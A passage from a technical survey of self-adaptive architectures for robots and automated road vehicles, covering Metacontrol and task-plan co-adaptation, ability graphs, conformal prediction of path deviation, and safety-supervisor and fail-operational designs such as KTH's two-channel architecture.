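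Rezende Silva and colleagues argue that the slower approach takes less engineering effort. A behaviour tree mixes the rules for adapting the software with the rules for carrying out the mission, so changing one tends to affect the other. They counted 57 elements that engineers had to write for the behaviour-tree version of SUAVE and 30 for the ROSA version, though they cautioned that an element may be harder to write in one than in the other. For a robot with two foreseeable faults and one mission, the tree looks like the better choice. The case for a model gets stronger as the number of faults and missions grows, but SUAVE is too small to test that.

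### Adapting the task as well as the software

Metacontrol keeps a robot's current functions working, but sometimes no available configuration can do the current task. *Runtime Architecture and Task Plan Co-Adaptation for Autonomous Robots with Metaplan* (Zwanepol, Rezende Silva and Hernández Corbato, 2023) describes Metaplan, which connects the metacontroller to a task planner. Each action in the planner's library lists the functions it needs, and the planner may use an action only if a function design is available for each of them. Metaplan makes a new plan, specifying both actions and configurations, whenever the available designs change or an objective goes into error.

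The worked example for Metaplan is a wheeled robot that has to cross a building. The shortest route includes a corridor full of obstacles, which requires a safety level above 0.8. The two designs that use the Kinect have levels of 1.0 and 0.9, but the lidar designs reach only 0.4. If the Kinect fails just before the corridor, ordinary Metacontrol could switch to the lidar, but no lidar design is safe enough for the corridor. Metaplan switches to the lidar and sends the robot by another route. The researchers simulated this example only at the level of plans, by marking the Kinect designs as unavailable. They also ran Metaplan in the SUAVE simulator, where a sudden loss of battery charge made the vehicle slow down and visit a charging station before resuming its search. They left planning time and larger problems to future work.

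ROSA addresses the same problem by recording in its knowledge base which functions each action needs. In a longer version of SUAVE, the battery runs down within 200 seconds, and when the charge falls below 25 per cent, the vehicle can no longer search or inspect and has to recharge. The behaviour tree again reacted faster than ROSA, in 1.1 seconds against 2.5, and its vehicle inspected about 10 per cent more pipeline. ROSA also picks a configuration only when an action starts, so it can begin a mission whose later steps turn out to be impossible.

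*Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (Rezende Silva, John and colleagues, 2026) describes PLANTA, which plans the whole mission in advance. It translates the ontology and its rules into the language of a standard planner and adds reconfigurations as actions. A plan might be to activate the high spiral, search, switch to pipeline following, and inspect. While the vehicle searches, the system keeps checking that the functions it needs are active and use the best available designs, and that all others are off. If visibility drops, one of these conditions fails and the planner makes a new plan.

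An earlier method, by Cámara and colleagues, used the probabilities of future events to calculate an optimal plan, which took 15.1 seconds on average for a map with 58 locations. On a ground-robot task adapted from that work, PLANTA's median planning time was a third as long and its peak memory use about a seventh as large. The routes and final battery charge were nearly the same. PLANTA needs less time and memory because it accepts any plan that works and ignores the chance of future faults. It therefore replans only after a fault, which is too late if the robot has already entered a corridor that it can't leave with its remaining sensors.

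### Who guarantees that the model is right

Some of the self-model can come from the software itself. The MROS tools extract a robot's nodes and connections from its source code or from the running system, and check that connected nodes use the same message type. They generate both the ontology and the launch files from this description. While the robot runs, a monitor compares the nodes that are present with those that should be. The self-model is therefore unlikely to list a node that doesn't exist, and a configuration is unlikely to start with a missing connection.

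The expected qualities are different because engineers have to supply them as numbers. In one example from Bozhinoski and colleagues, a fast laser configuration has values of 0.41 for safety and 0.48 for energy, while a slower camera configuration has 0.71 for safety and 0.33 for energy. The tools can check that these values are present but not that they are true. SUAVE shows how much such numbers can depend on judgement. Its original model lets the vehicle use the high spiral in 2 metres of visibility, whereas the ROSA model of the same mission requires 3.25 metres. The vehicle's search settings may have changed between the models, but in 2.5 metres of visibility they would lead to different decisions. If the lower figure is wrong, the vehicle will swim over the pipeline without detecting it, and no rule will report an error.

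A robot could correct such numbers from experience. Bozhinoski and colleagues were investigating neural networks that predict quality, and Rezende Silva and colleagues suggest that ROSA could learn new values, or even new constraints, during operation. The metacontroller would then be an adaptive supervisor, which is harder to test.

The metacontroller is also a program that can crash. In 2014, Sanz and colleagues were working on applying metacontrol to the metacontroller. This would let it repair some of its own faults, but it wouldn't solve the problem that every supervisor can fail and so needs a supervisor of its own.

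### Between stopping one component and starting the next

When MROS replaces move_base, no node calculates motion commands for several seconds. If the wheels kept following the last command at half a metre per second, the robot would roll about 2 metres without avoiding obstacles. If the base stops when commands stop arriving, the robot stands still. It probably stands still, because the risk and energy readings in the plotted run fall sharply at each reconfiguration. That is usually acceptable on a factory floor. But a car at 108 km/h travels 129 metres in 4.3 seconds, and it can't safely drive that far without a controller or stop suddenly in its lane.

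Unlike a Simplex system, MROS has no fallback controller to drive the robot during the gap. It saves the robot's destination, but the old node's other data, such as recently detected obstacles, disappear with the process unless engineers arrange to keep them. The new node may also fail to start. The monitor can then report it missing and the metacontroller can try another design, but this adds a second gap.

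SUAVE uses the newer ROS 2, in which some nodes can switch between active and inactive states without shutting down. The metacontroller can change the vehicle's altitude without killing and relaunching the search program. A fast vehicle would do better to start the new component before disconnecting the old one, as the car in the fog did with its trackers. That requires enough computing power to run both at once, and it's impossible if they need exclusive use of the same sensor or actuator.

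A change can be unstable even when the gap is short. The early metamodel described components and functions but not their behaviour over time, so it could not represent the danger of swapping a controller halfway round a bend. The visibility rule also has a single threshold between the high and medium spirals, so the vehicle could switch repeatedly between them if readings hover around 2 metres. Simplex designers prevent this kind of chatter with hysteresis. SUAVE's simulated visibility varies smoothly and crosses each threshold cleanly, so it would not expose the problem.

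### Faults that nobody listed

A dead laser driver is easy to detect because a node is missing, but when a laser is knocked slightly out of line, its driver still runs and its distances look plausible, so the monitor reports no fault. If the safety observer uses distances from the same laser, it will calculate a safe margin while the robot drives towards a shelf. This is another common-cause failure, and the robot can't detect it by reasoning over the model.

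The supervisor can remedy a fault it detects only if engineers have already specified the remedy. The tool paper by Rezende Silva and colleagues gives 27 configurations for the factory robot, and the main MROS paper gives 30. The difference appears to be the three configurations that Bozhinoski and colleagues added with a 3D camera, so that the robot could carry on if its laser failed. The 73 per cent success rate after laser failures therefore applies to a fault that the engineers had prepared for. With only the original 27 configurations, the metacontroller would have detected the dead driver but had no sensor to switch to. Metaplan and PLANTA widen the choice by changing the task, but they too combine actions and designs from a list. Engineers can include a safe stop in that list, and would have to for a vehicle.

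*Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling for Unified Task-Driven Co-Design, Verification* (2026) raises this objection to such frameworks in general, because they select from software variants listed at design time. It proposes a model that can generate new combinations of hardware, software and behaviour. When no combination works, the model can be queried to find out why and how much would have to change. Such an explanation would help an engineer more than a robot that has to act within a second.

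A language model could conceivably produce unlisted remedies too. Given the diagnostic messages and the launch files, it might suggest restarting a driver with a different setting, or combining two nodes in a way no engineer had considered. ROSA and PLANTA instead rely on logical rules and conventional planners. A language model would be a learned supervisor with access to every component, and might produce different remedies for the same fault on different days. An ontology could rule out some bad suggestions, such as a configuration that needs a broken sensor. But it couldn't be used to predict how safely the robot would drive with a new combination, because it contains expected qualities only for designs that engineers have already described.

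## Self-aware road vehicles: the Braunschweig designs

Metacontrol picks a configuration using quality figures that engineers wrote down beforehand. In a car, such figures soon go out of date, because brakes wear, lenses get dirty and a damaged steering actuator may still partly work. Many researchers have therefore designed cars that assess their own abilities on the road and adapt to them. In *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Architectures for Automated Driving Systems*, Sorokos, Wolf and colleagues (2024) compared a selection of these designs, using criteria from standards, earlier research and a list of properties that such a vehicle should have. They applied the criteria to a Level 3 highway pilot, which drives and monitors itself on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. The designs shared no common framework and dealt with different problems, often at different levels of abstraction,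 so they were hard to compare and even harder to combine in one car. For example, a design that restarts failed programs may not cover when the car should stop overtaking.

Engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany have worked on linking faulty parts to driving decisions by giving the car a description of its current abilities, which its planner can use to choose manoeuvres. They developed the approach further in two joint research projects, UNICARagil and autotech.agil. The first produced four driverless prototypes, and about 40 institutions continued work on the same vehicles in the second.

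### Self-perception

In *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017), Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues arranged the car's software as an upside-down U. Sensor data rise through a perception column, and commands descend through a planning and control column, each with three levels. On the planning side, navigation chooses the route, guidance chooses manoeuvres such as a lane change, and stabilisation holds the course and speed.

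The perception column is divided into environment perception, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, and self-perception, which uses sensors that measure the car itself, such as gyroscopes, steering-angle sensors and battery gauges. Self-perception includes self-monitoring, which records separate facts, such as an error in one component, and self-representation, which links these facts into a description of the whole vehicle. For example, self-monitoring might record that the front left brake is overheating, and self-representation would connect that brake to the car's ability to stop.

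The self-representation is a self-model, as in other reflective systems. The architecture combines it with the model of the surroundings into a "scene" and sends this to the guidance level. The planner therefore receives one description that includes both the lorry 60 metres ahead and the weak brakes. In Metacontrol, a separate program reads the self-model and changes the robot's software, whereas here the planner can read it and change its own decisions, so part of the supervisor sits inside the functional layer. Engineers dispute whether monitoring should be integrated like this or kept separate. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) wanted the planner to adapt but thought a redundant fallback might also be necessary, since a tactical decision can take seconds.

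Ulbrich and colleagues applied the architecture to real vehicles in two projects, one on automated city driving and one on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders. This is good evidence that the architecture is practical, but we can learn little from it about how well a car can judge its own abilities.

### Skill and ability graphs

To decide how to drive with an overheating brake, the car needs a record of which abilities depend on that brake. Engineers record these dependencies in a skill graph while designing the car. They might start with the skill of following a lane marking on a motorway and require the car to stay within a certain distance of it. They then work out how accurately the car must estimate its position and how closely its controller must follow the planned path. An ability graph is the equivalent for a car in operation, with a measure of current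 quality at each node.

The graphs developed from earlier networks in which each ability was a program for one task. According to Nolte and colleagues, later researchers separated abilities from the programs that implement them. "Keep distance" is then the same ability whether the car measures the gap by radar or lidar.

Suppose a car's brakes wear until its hardest braking falls from 8 to 5 metres per second squared. The rating of "decelerate" drops from 1 to 5/8, or about 0.63. "Keep distance" depends on "decelerate" and "detect vehicles ahead". Under a simple rule that gives an ability the lowest rating among those it depends on, "keep distance" also drops to 0.63. "Stay in lane" stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on the brakes.

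At 72 km/h and with a reaction time of half a second, the car's stopping distance has risen from 35 to 50 metres. The planner can now respond by slowing the car to 59 km/h, which brings the distance back to 35 metres.

A single rating can hide a problem. If detection then becomes slower and the reaction time doubles to one second, the car's stopping distance from 72 km/h grows by 10 metres to 60. But if the engineers rate the slower detection at 0.7, "keep distance" stays at 0.63, because the weakest-link rule counts only the lowest rating. Better rules are possible, though somebody still has to choose one. One of the earlier designs combined measurements by fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth.

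The car also needs recent evidence for its ratings. If it has braked only gently for a month, it has no recent direct measurement of how hard it can brake. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal for occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres, in which the car tests its remaining abilities. A firm stop on an empty road would be one such test.

### Choosing what to measure

The measurements behind the ratings are called performance indicators. Engineers have to choose them early, because each may need a sensor, a data connection and computing time. During autotech.agil, Schubert, Loba and colleagues developed a process for choosing them, which they describe in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026). The process divides the work among safety engineers, experts on individual functions, engineers responsible for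 the overall architecture, and coordinators.

The safety engineers work backward from accidents the car must avoid. A car could hit someone on a pedestrian crossing if its perception software misses them, so they ask for the probability of a miss. The car can't measure this directly, because a pedestrian it has missed does not appear in its data. The function experts therefore suggest substitutes. For example, several neural networks can process the same image, and disagreement between them suggests uncertainty. Darkness, weather and the car's speed also affect detection, and the car can measure all of them.

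Function experts also use known faults to decide what to monitor. Direct sunlight can overexpose a camera, a plastic bag can cover its lens, and its electronics can overheat. The experts might therefore request a temperature reading and a signal that shows when the perception function has failed. If a whole computer fails, it can't report the failure, so other hardware has to check for a regular "heartbeat" signal from it.

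The coordinators collect the proposals in a log, merge duplicates and make sure each indicator has a description, a unit and a range of possible values. Recording how uncertain the indicator is also helps. The architecture engineers then work out whether the car can supply and transmit each indicator in time. If it can't, the car will lack that information on the road unless the group finds another way to get it.

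Before this process, people in autotech.agil often didn't know what information their colleagues needed or who should specify it. Safety engineers understood why the car needed indicators, but function experts often saw them as extra work. Explaining who needed the information, and why, made the function experts more willing to help. In joint workshops, safety engineers found it easier to start from accidents, while function experts found it easier to start from faults. The team had also underestimated how hard it would be for newcomers to understand the architecture inherited from UNICARagil. A web-based tool helped them see what was connected to what, but it had no formal links between an interface and the requirement behind it. An engineer could therefore remove a temperature signal without learning that an ability rating depended on it.

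These lessons are the developers' own account of one project, without a comparison group. The process also doesn't determine how the car should adapt to what it monitors, which is the decision that matters most for safety. For example, it can give the planner a camera temperature, but it doesn't set the temperature at which the car should slow down. Schubert and colleagues discussed such adaptations in further workshops but found no simple way to derive them within the process. They knew of no comparable published process from industry, although the robotaxi company Zoox has described a "robot monitor" that assesses the vehicle's overall health.

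In *Self-Awareness in Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Schlatow, Möstl and colleagues warned that the layers of a vehicle may make contradictory decisions if each manages itself independently. For example, an overheating computer might slow its processor to cool down just as the driving software starts a second perception program to compensate for a dirty lens.

### Predicting how far a damaged car will stray

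The Braunschweig engineers predicted in metres how well the car would perform one ability, following a planned path. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, used a simulation of MOBILE, an electric research car with a separate drive, brake and steering actuator at each wheel. When one wheel is faulty, a fault-tolerant controller uses the others to compensate. The planner needs a prediction of how well this will work before the car starts a manoeuvre, because by the time the car can measure a large deviation, it may be unable to recover.

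Reachability analysis calculates all the states that a vehicle could reach, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the vehicle's state. Engineers often consider more than five too many for use during driving, and a model of MOBILE may need ten. Schubert and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the largest sideways deviation from the planned path. Its inputs are the lane's width and curvature, the planned speeds and acceleration limit, and the share of steering angle, steering speed and torque that remains at each wheel.

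They combined 50 stretches of Braunschweig's ring road with 20 sets of manoeuvre settings and 20 actuator states, including the fault-free one. This gave 20,000 simulated lane changes, all to the left and at 30 to 50 km/h. They used 16,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. Because the training faults were simulated, a dangerous fault would not need to occur in the car before its effects could be predicted. The network is a learned part of the self-model, but it does not keep learning on the road.

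### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. Suppose engineers test a predictor on 99 runs that were not used to train it, and record how far the true deviation exceeded the prediction in each run. For a target of 90 per cent, the bound is the 90th smallest of these errors. If that error is 6 centimetres and the predicted deviation for the car's next manoeuvre is 20 centimetres, the planner should allow for 26 centimetres.

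To see why this works, add the error from the next run to the list, making 100. If that run is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the bound. In general, with *n* calibration errors and a permitted miss rate *α*, the bound is the *k*th smallest error, where

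*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

This works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, though a poor predictor will produce a bound too large to be useful.

The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Independent runs drawn from the same distribution are exchangeable, and Schubert and colleagues stated the condition in this stricter form. The condition fails if 99 runs on dry roads come before a run on ice, because the ice makes a large error more likely in the last run than in the others.

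They used a version called conformalized quantile regression. The network outputs a low and a high estimate, and the error is the distance from the true deviation to the nearest end of that range, counted as negative when the deviation lies inside. Calibration then widens or narrows the range by the chosen error. Unlike a fixed margin of 6 centimetres, the range can be narrow for an easy manoeuvre and wide for one whose outcome is hard to predict.

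In the tests, the ranges contained the true deviation in 88.4 per cent of runs for a target of 90 per cent, 93.7 per cent for a target of 95 and 99.1 per cent for a target of 99. Coverage fell below the target at four of the six levels tested, by at most 1.6 percentage points. These shortfalls do not contradict the theory, because with 2,000 calibration runs and 2,000 test runs, chance alone can easily shift a result by a point. At the 99 per cent level, the median range was 8 centimetres wide, but the widest tenth were at least 42 centimetres wide.

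Schubert and colleagues then showed how a planner might use the upper end of the range. In their scenario, MOBILE is travelling at 50 km/h when it comes up behind a stopped vehicle and must change lanes or stop. A lane change leaves 41 centimetres to spare on each side at the narrowest point. In one example, a fault severely restricts the steering of the front right wheel, and the planner evaluates a lane change with an acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared. The planner would allow the lane change if it used the 95 per cent bound of 24 centimetres, but reject it if it used the 99 per cent bound of 53 centimetres. In the simulation, the car strayed by 19 centimetres.

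The published example covers 30 combinations of actuator state and acceleration limit. With the 95 per cent bound, the planner would have rejected seven of them. Five of those rejections would have been false interventions, because the car would have stayed within the 41 centimetres. In three other combinations the true deviation was larger than the bound but still fitted within the lane. In one of these three, the true deviation was 27 centimetres, the 95 per cent bound was 26 and the 99 per cent bound was only 18. The 99 per cent bound should have been more cautious, but it was tighter because Schubert and colleagues had trained a separate network for each target.

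### Equalized coverage

A bound that holds for 90 per cent of runs overall may hold for 99 per cent of runs on straight roads and fail in most sharp bends, if sharp bends are rare enough. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) addressed this with equalized coverage. They still trained one network on all the training data, but calibrated it separately for each group of runs, so each group has its own sorted list of errors and its own margin.

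The new dataset combined 222 stretches of road, 15 manoeuvres and 10 actuator states for each manoeuvre, giving 33,300 simulated runs. The manoeuvres included lane changes in both directions and ordinary lane following. Reuter and colleagues set aside 4,000 runs for calibration and 4,000 for testing, and divided the roads by whether they contained a bend with a radius smaller than about 333 metres. The target was 90 per cent.

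| Calibration | All test runs | Straighter lanes | Curvier lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One margin for all runs | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| One margin per group | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With a single margin, the car would have fallen outside its predicted range almost three times as often on curvier lanes as on straighter ones. Separate margins removed the difference with almost no effect on overall coverage.

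Choosing the groups is harder than calibrating them. Reuter and colleagues found no guidance in the original work on equalized coverage, so they compared several statistical measures. Curvature ranked first on two of them, but a test for uneven scatter pointed most strongly to runs in which at least two actuator values had fallen to a tenth of normal or less. They chose curvature because it gave the best results in training, and reported coverage only for the two curvature groups. The bound could therefore still fail more often when the car is badly damaged and the planner most depends on it.

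Using more groups would help only if there were enough data. The network has 12 inputs that describe faults, and splitting each into "mild" and "severe" would create 4,096 groups for 4,000 calibration runs.

In one example, a car meets an obstacle on a straight road with about 75 centimetres to spare on each side. Its front right wheel retains only 15 per cent of its steering angle and 2 per cent of its steering speed, and other wheels are damaged too. The planner tests five limits on sideways acceleration. At 4 metres per second squared, the bound on the car's sideways deviation is 56 centimetres, which is within the margin. At 4.5 it is 87 centimetres, so the planner rejects that option. If the planner rejected all five, the car would brake to a stop in its lane, which is its minimal risk condition.

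### When adaptation changes the driving

The planner uses the bound to decide how to drive, which can undermine the condition the bound depends on. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 manoeuvres, and the true deviation would exceed the bound in 100 of them. It rejects 300 because their bounds are too large. Manoeuvres whose deviations the network has underestimated tend to have small bounds, so most of them pass. If 90 of the 100 are among the 700 accepted, the deviation will exceed the bound in almost 13 per cent of the manoeuvres the car performs, compared with 10 per cent of those it considered, even though the calibration was correct.

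Adaptation can also take the car outside the calibration data. Both datasets cover speeds from 30 to 50 km/h. A damaged car that slows to 20 km/h would probably follow its path more easily, so the bound might well be too large, but conformal prediction would no longer provide any guarantee.

The Braunschweig engineers' simulations include the controller's adaptation to faults, so this adaptation does not invalidate the calibration. The engineers also gave severe faults and demanding manoeuvres far more weight than these would have in normal driving, and in 2024 Schubert and colleagues described conclusions from such data as "rather conservative". The conclusions are plausibly conservative for average driving, but that doesn't ensure coverage for the particular manoeuvres a planner selects.

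Equalized coverage helps when adaptation changes only how often the car encounters each group. If the car moved entirely to curvier roads, coverage with a single margin would fall to about 85 per cent, but with separate margins it would stay near 91. Equalized coverage does not help if the planner favours the underestimated manoeuvres within a group. Engineers could instead run the planner in the simulation and calibrate on the manoeuvres it chooses. But each new bound would change those choices, so the engineers would need to repeat the process and check that it converges.

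Reuter and colleagues do not claim that their method works outside the conditions in the data. The method also covers only the car's deviation from a planned path, so it does not ensure that the path is safe or that the car has detected a pedestrian. Schubert and colleagues suggest combining prior training with learning on the road, which would turn the predictor into an adaptive supervisor.

Both experiments were entirely in simulation. The 2024 simulation had no sensor noise or delays, and the network had no input for tyre grip, so it would predict the same deviation on a wet street as on a dry one. The method also relies on a fault detector to measure how much each actuator can still do. If the detector reports full steering at a wheel that has lost half of it, the network predicts how the car would behave with full steering at that wheel.

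Reuter and colleagues think the predictor needs real-world validation before anyone relies on it. Calibration would be demanding because a 99 per cent bound needs at least 99 runs in every group. For groups with severe faults, engineers would have to drive a real car repeatedly with its steering deliberately impaired.

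## A separate safety supervisor for automated driving: the KTH design

In the Braunschweig designs, the planner reads a description of the car's abilities and drives accordingly. But a faulty planner may ignore that description, even when it lists weak brakes. Engineers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, proposed giving the car a second, simpler driving system that checks the first and can take over from it. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described this safety supervisor for cars at Level 3 and above, in which nobody has to watch the road continuously.

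The KTH designers saw problems with adding a second main driving system. An identical copy would keep the car going if one computer broke, but it would contain the same bugs, and it would be no easier to show that either system was safe. A different system might disagree with the first, and the car would need some way to decide between them.

The KTH design extends Simplex, in which engineers work out the recoverable region in advance for a machine whose equations they know. Nobody can list every situation a car will meet on a public road, so the KTH supervisor also has to estimate risk while the car is driving.

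### Two channels and three loops

The nominal channel uses a MAPE-K loop to do the ordinary driving. Its analysis step locates objects, predicts how they will move and estimates the current risk. Its planning step chooses a behaviour, such as a lane change, and works out the path and the commands. The vehicle platform (steering, brakes, engine and power supply) carries out the commands.

The supervisor channel has two loops, which share sensors and a knowledge store. One checks the nominal channel for critical errors and operates the switch that removes that channel from control. The other plans a safe manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road. It runs all the time, although its commands reach the platform only after the first loop has operated the switch. If it started only when the nominal channel failed and took one second to find the surrounding cars, a car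 at 108 km/h would travel 30 metres with neither channel controlling it.

To judge the nominal channel, the supervisor receives the state of the channel's sensors, its self-diagnosis, the objects it has detected with their expected movements, and its planned path. This information gives the supervisor a richer self-model than a Simplex decision module has. The knowledge store also holds a simplified model of the surroundings and the rules for taking over.

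The supervisor can fail too. As a simple precaution, it can send the nominal channel a regular "live signal". If the signal stops, the nominal channel should bring the car to a minimal risk condition while it still can. A car that must stay in service after such a failure could carry a redundant supervisor instead.

Törngren and colleagues rejected a supervisor that only braked, because a sudden stop in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel can be dangerous. Their supervisor must be able to sense its surroundings and steer for a short time, which makes it far more complicated than a brake-only design or the fallback that steadies a pendulum. They wanted it to behave predictably and preferred algorithms based on physical models, whose workings engineers can inspect.

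### Who handles which hazard

Törngren and colleagues divided the sources of danger between the channels. "Design errors" in the table are systematic faults, such as software bugs.

| Source of danger | What detects it during driving |
|---|---|
| Other road users and the traffic situation | Nominal channel |
| Faults in the vehicle platform | Nominal channel |
| Hardware faults and design errors in the nominal channel | Its own error detection, and the supervisor |
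| Hardware faults and design errors in the supervisor | Its own error detection, and the nominal channel when the live signal stops |
| One cause that disables both channels | Neither |
| Performance limits of either channel | Undecided |

The nominal channel is thus responsible for handling a careless driver in the next lane, since it has better information about the road. The supervisor's main job is to respond when the nominal channel goes wrong. The design addresses common-cause failures only through precautions during development.

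The undecided row matters most. A performance limit causes trouble when every part works as intended but the car still misjudges the situation. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test video. A car turning right at a junction correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian but didn't predict that he would cross the street. The car kept going until its human driver intervened.

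They also analysed over 2,500 disengagements (occasions when a test car left automated mode) from California's reports for 2021. Shortcomings of this kind caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The ratio is rough because the companies' descriptions are often vague, and the cars of 2021 are now old. But if it is close to right, the KTH design gives the supervisor clear responsibility for faults, which are the smaller part of the problem.

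### When the supervisor takes over

The supervisor uses two sets of rules, called internal and external safety constraints. Internal constraints concern the nominal channel's own condition. They cover error reports and the car's behaviour, such as whether it is following the nominal channel's planned path. If that path bends left and the car goes straight on, something has failed, even if no program reports an error.

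External constraints concern the traffic. Let *m* stand for what the sensors observe, and let *R* be the estimated risk over the next Δ*t* seconds, taking account of both the probability of harm and its severity. The situation is acceptable as long as

*R*(*m*, Δ*t*) < *R*<sub>max</sub>.

Engineers can't write an internal check for every possible error. This rule is meant to catch the errors they miss, because a bug that nobody listed may still bring the car too close to something. The internal checks can reveal a fault before the situation becomes dangerous.

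High risk alone doesn't prove that the nominal channel has failed. Suppose another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower. The nominal channel ought to brake or swerve, and the supervisor should take over only if it does neither or violates an internal constraint while doing so. The supervisor therefore has to give the nominal channel time to respond, but half the gap is gone after half a second with no response. If the supervisor acts sooner, it may take control from a channel that was already about to brake.

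Törngren and colleagues did not specify the threshold or the look-ahead time. They described the difficulty of formulating such constraints as a key lesson. Their work is a position paper and includes no experiments.

### Independence and ISO 26262

Separate channels also make certification easier. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, ranks safety requirements from A to D (strictest). These Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) depend on how severe an accident could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) analyses what could happen if an automated Renault Mégane's control software stops following the planned path or speed. This hazard rates D on a one-lane road with heavy traffic, crossing pedestrians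 and bad weather, but only B in another scenario.

Developing a large perception and planning system to level D would be very expensive, and no accepted method exists for doing so with neural networks. The standard permits decomposition, in which two sufficiently independent elements each satisfy the same safety requirement and one or both can have a lower level. A level D requirement can be split into two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. The last option suits a supervisor because the small channel meets the strict requirement, which allows the large one to be complicated.

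All of this depends on the two channels failing independently. Suppose each channel fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail on about one trip in a million, a hundred times as often. Making either channel ten times more reliable against its own faults would hardly change that figure.

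### What separation costs

To be independent, the supervisor needs its own sensors. Törngren and colleagues wanted an additional set for it, perhaps an improved version of those used for today's emergency braking. These sensors add cost, and the two channels still share brakes and steering. The supervisor also receives the nominal channel's list of objects, and if it relies on that list to judge risk, it will miss a cyclist that the nominal channel missed.

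Even separate sensors may fail together in heavy snow. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, model four architectures and assume that common-cause failures affect only complex components, which may share software or design. They assume that simple components, which engineers can verify completely, fail independently. They class a monitor that checks paths against its own model of the surroundings as complex. By that standard, a supervisor that can find a path to the hard shoulder is too complex for engineers to assume that it fails independently.

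Different channels also disagree when nothing is wrong. One may pass a parked van on the left while the other stops behind it, and both may be safe. Fu and colleagues note that this makes ordinary majority voting unsuitable for diverse driving systems. Drago and colleagues model a three-channel design that accepts outputs if they are similar enough. If all three differ too much, the voters trigger a stored stopping manoeuvre, so a fault-free car may stop because its channels planned different safe manoeuvres.

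The KTH design avoids voting by giving the supervisor final authority. The drawback is that every false alarm causes an unnecessary takeover. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving two hours a day would average two unnecessary takeovers daily, some of them in fast traffic.

A simple supervisor will probably raise more false alarms because it understands less of the scene. It could handle the pedestrian at the junction by treating everyone near the kerb as about to step out, but then it would also brake at every busy bus stop. Törngren and colleagues recognised that more defensive perception might catch some of the nominal channel's mistakes but might also create new hazards. They did not expect the supervisor to overcome all of the nominal channel's limits.

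Early tests at KTH left this problem out. *AD-EYE* (2019) describes a simulation platform and a case study in which the safety channel could always override the nominal channel. The safety channel received the true state of the simulated world, while only the nominal channel had to cope with realistic conditions. The study showed that the platform could run several control channels, but it did not show that a simple supervisor could recognise danger through its own sensors.

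Fu and colleagues proposed a different way to settle disagreements, called Daruma. It tests each channel's planned path against the other channels' pictures of the road. An arbiter then combines the results with ordinary fault detection to select the channel least likely to be wrong at that moment. To see whether this might be worthwhile, they ran three existing driving programs through the same simulated scenario. The results suggested that even an advanced program has moments when a less advanced one would do better. They had not yet evaluated the cross-checking itself, and the arbiter must correctly identify which program is performing poorly at a given moment.

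### Three related designs

*Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, 2018), from the University of Waterloo, addresses the choice between full operation and a safe stop. A car's operational design domain normally stays fixed after development. Colwell's car stores a version of this domain in memory and narrows it when a part fails, producing a restricted operational domain. If the car lost its rear radar, for example, the restricted domain might exclude lane changes but still let the car continue in its lane.

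As Nolte and colleagues describe this design, health monitors report on the car's components, and a manager turns their reports into restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the car is still within the restricted domain, and a supervisor selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell implemented the approach on Waterloo's research vehicle as a proof of concept. The approach depends on engineers knowing which restriction each failure requires, much as Metacontrol depends on the quality figures in its model.

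A team from the chip company NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology concentrated on the switching logic. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, designed a car with a nominal channel, a safety channel with its own sensors and network, and an emergency channel that brakes without using any sensors. Besides normal driving, the car has four degraded modes:

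- **Detour:** the safety channel has a fault, so the nominal channel drives to a repair shop.
- **Comfort stop:** the safety channel pulls over gently.
- **Safe stop:** the safety channel cuts power to the main vehicle controller and pulls over quickly, or stops in its lane if necessary.
- **Emergency stop:** the car brakes blindly as fast as it can.

The researchers modeled the design as a set of interacting state machines and ran a model checker, which covered over a billion states in the final version. They proved five requirements. Two are that the system never deadlocks and that exactly one non-faulty component controls the car at any time. The other three require the system to switch modes correctly after a fault.

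The exercise found a deadlock that ordinary road tests could easily have missed. In an early version of the design, the safety channel filled the main network with messages about a faulty sensor and then failed. The main vehicle controller detected the failure and tried to order a detour, but the network was too full to carry the order, and the controller could not receive the waiting messages until the order had gone out. The deadlock appeared only when the modelled network could hold three messages. The same design had passed every check when the network could hold one or two.

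The proof covers only the switching logic, not driving. In the model, the monitors detect every fault, the safety channel's network never fails and mode changes happen instantly. The only combinations of faults that can occur are those for which a degraded mode exists. The car also counts as safe as soon as a safe stop or an emergency stop begins, although a real car braking blindly on a motorway would still be in danger for several seconds.

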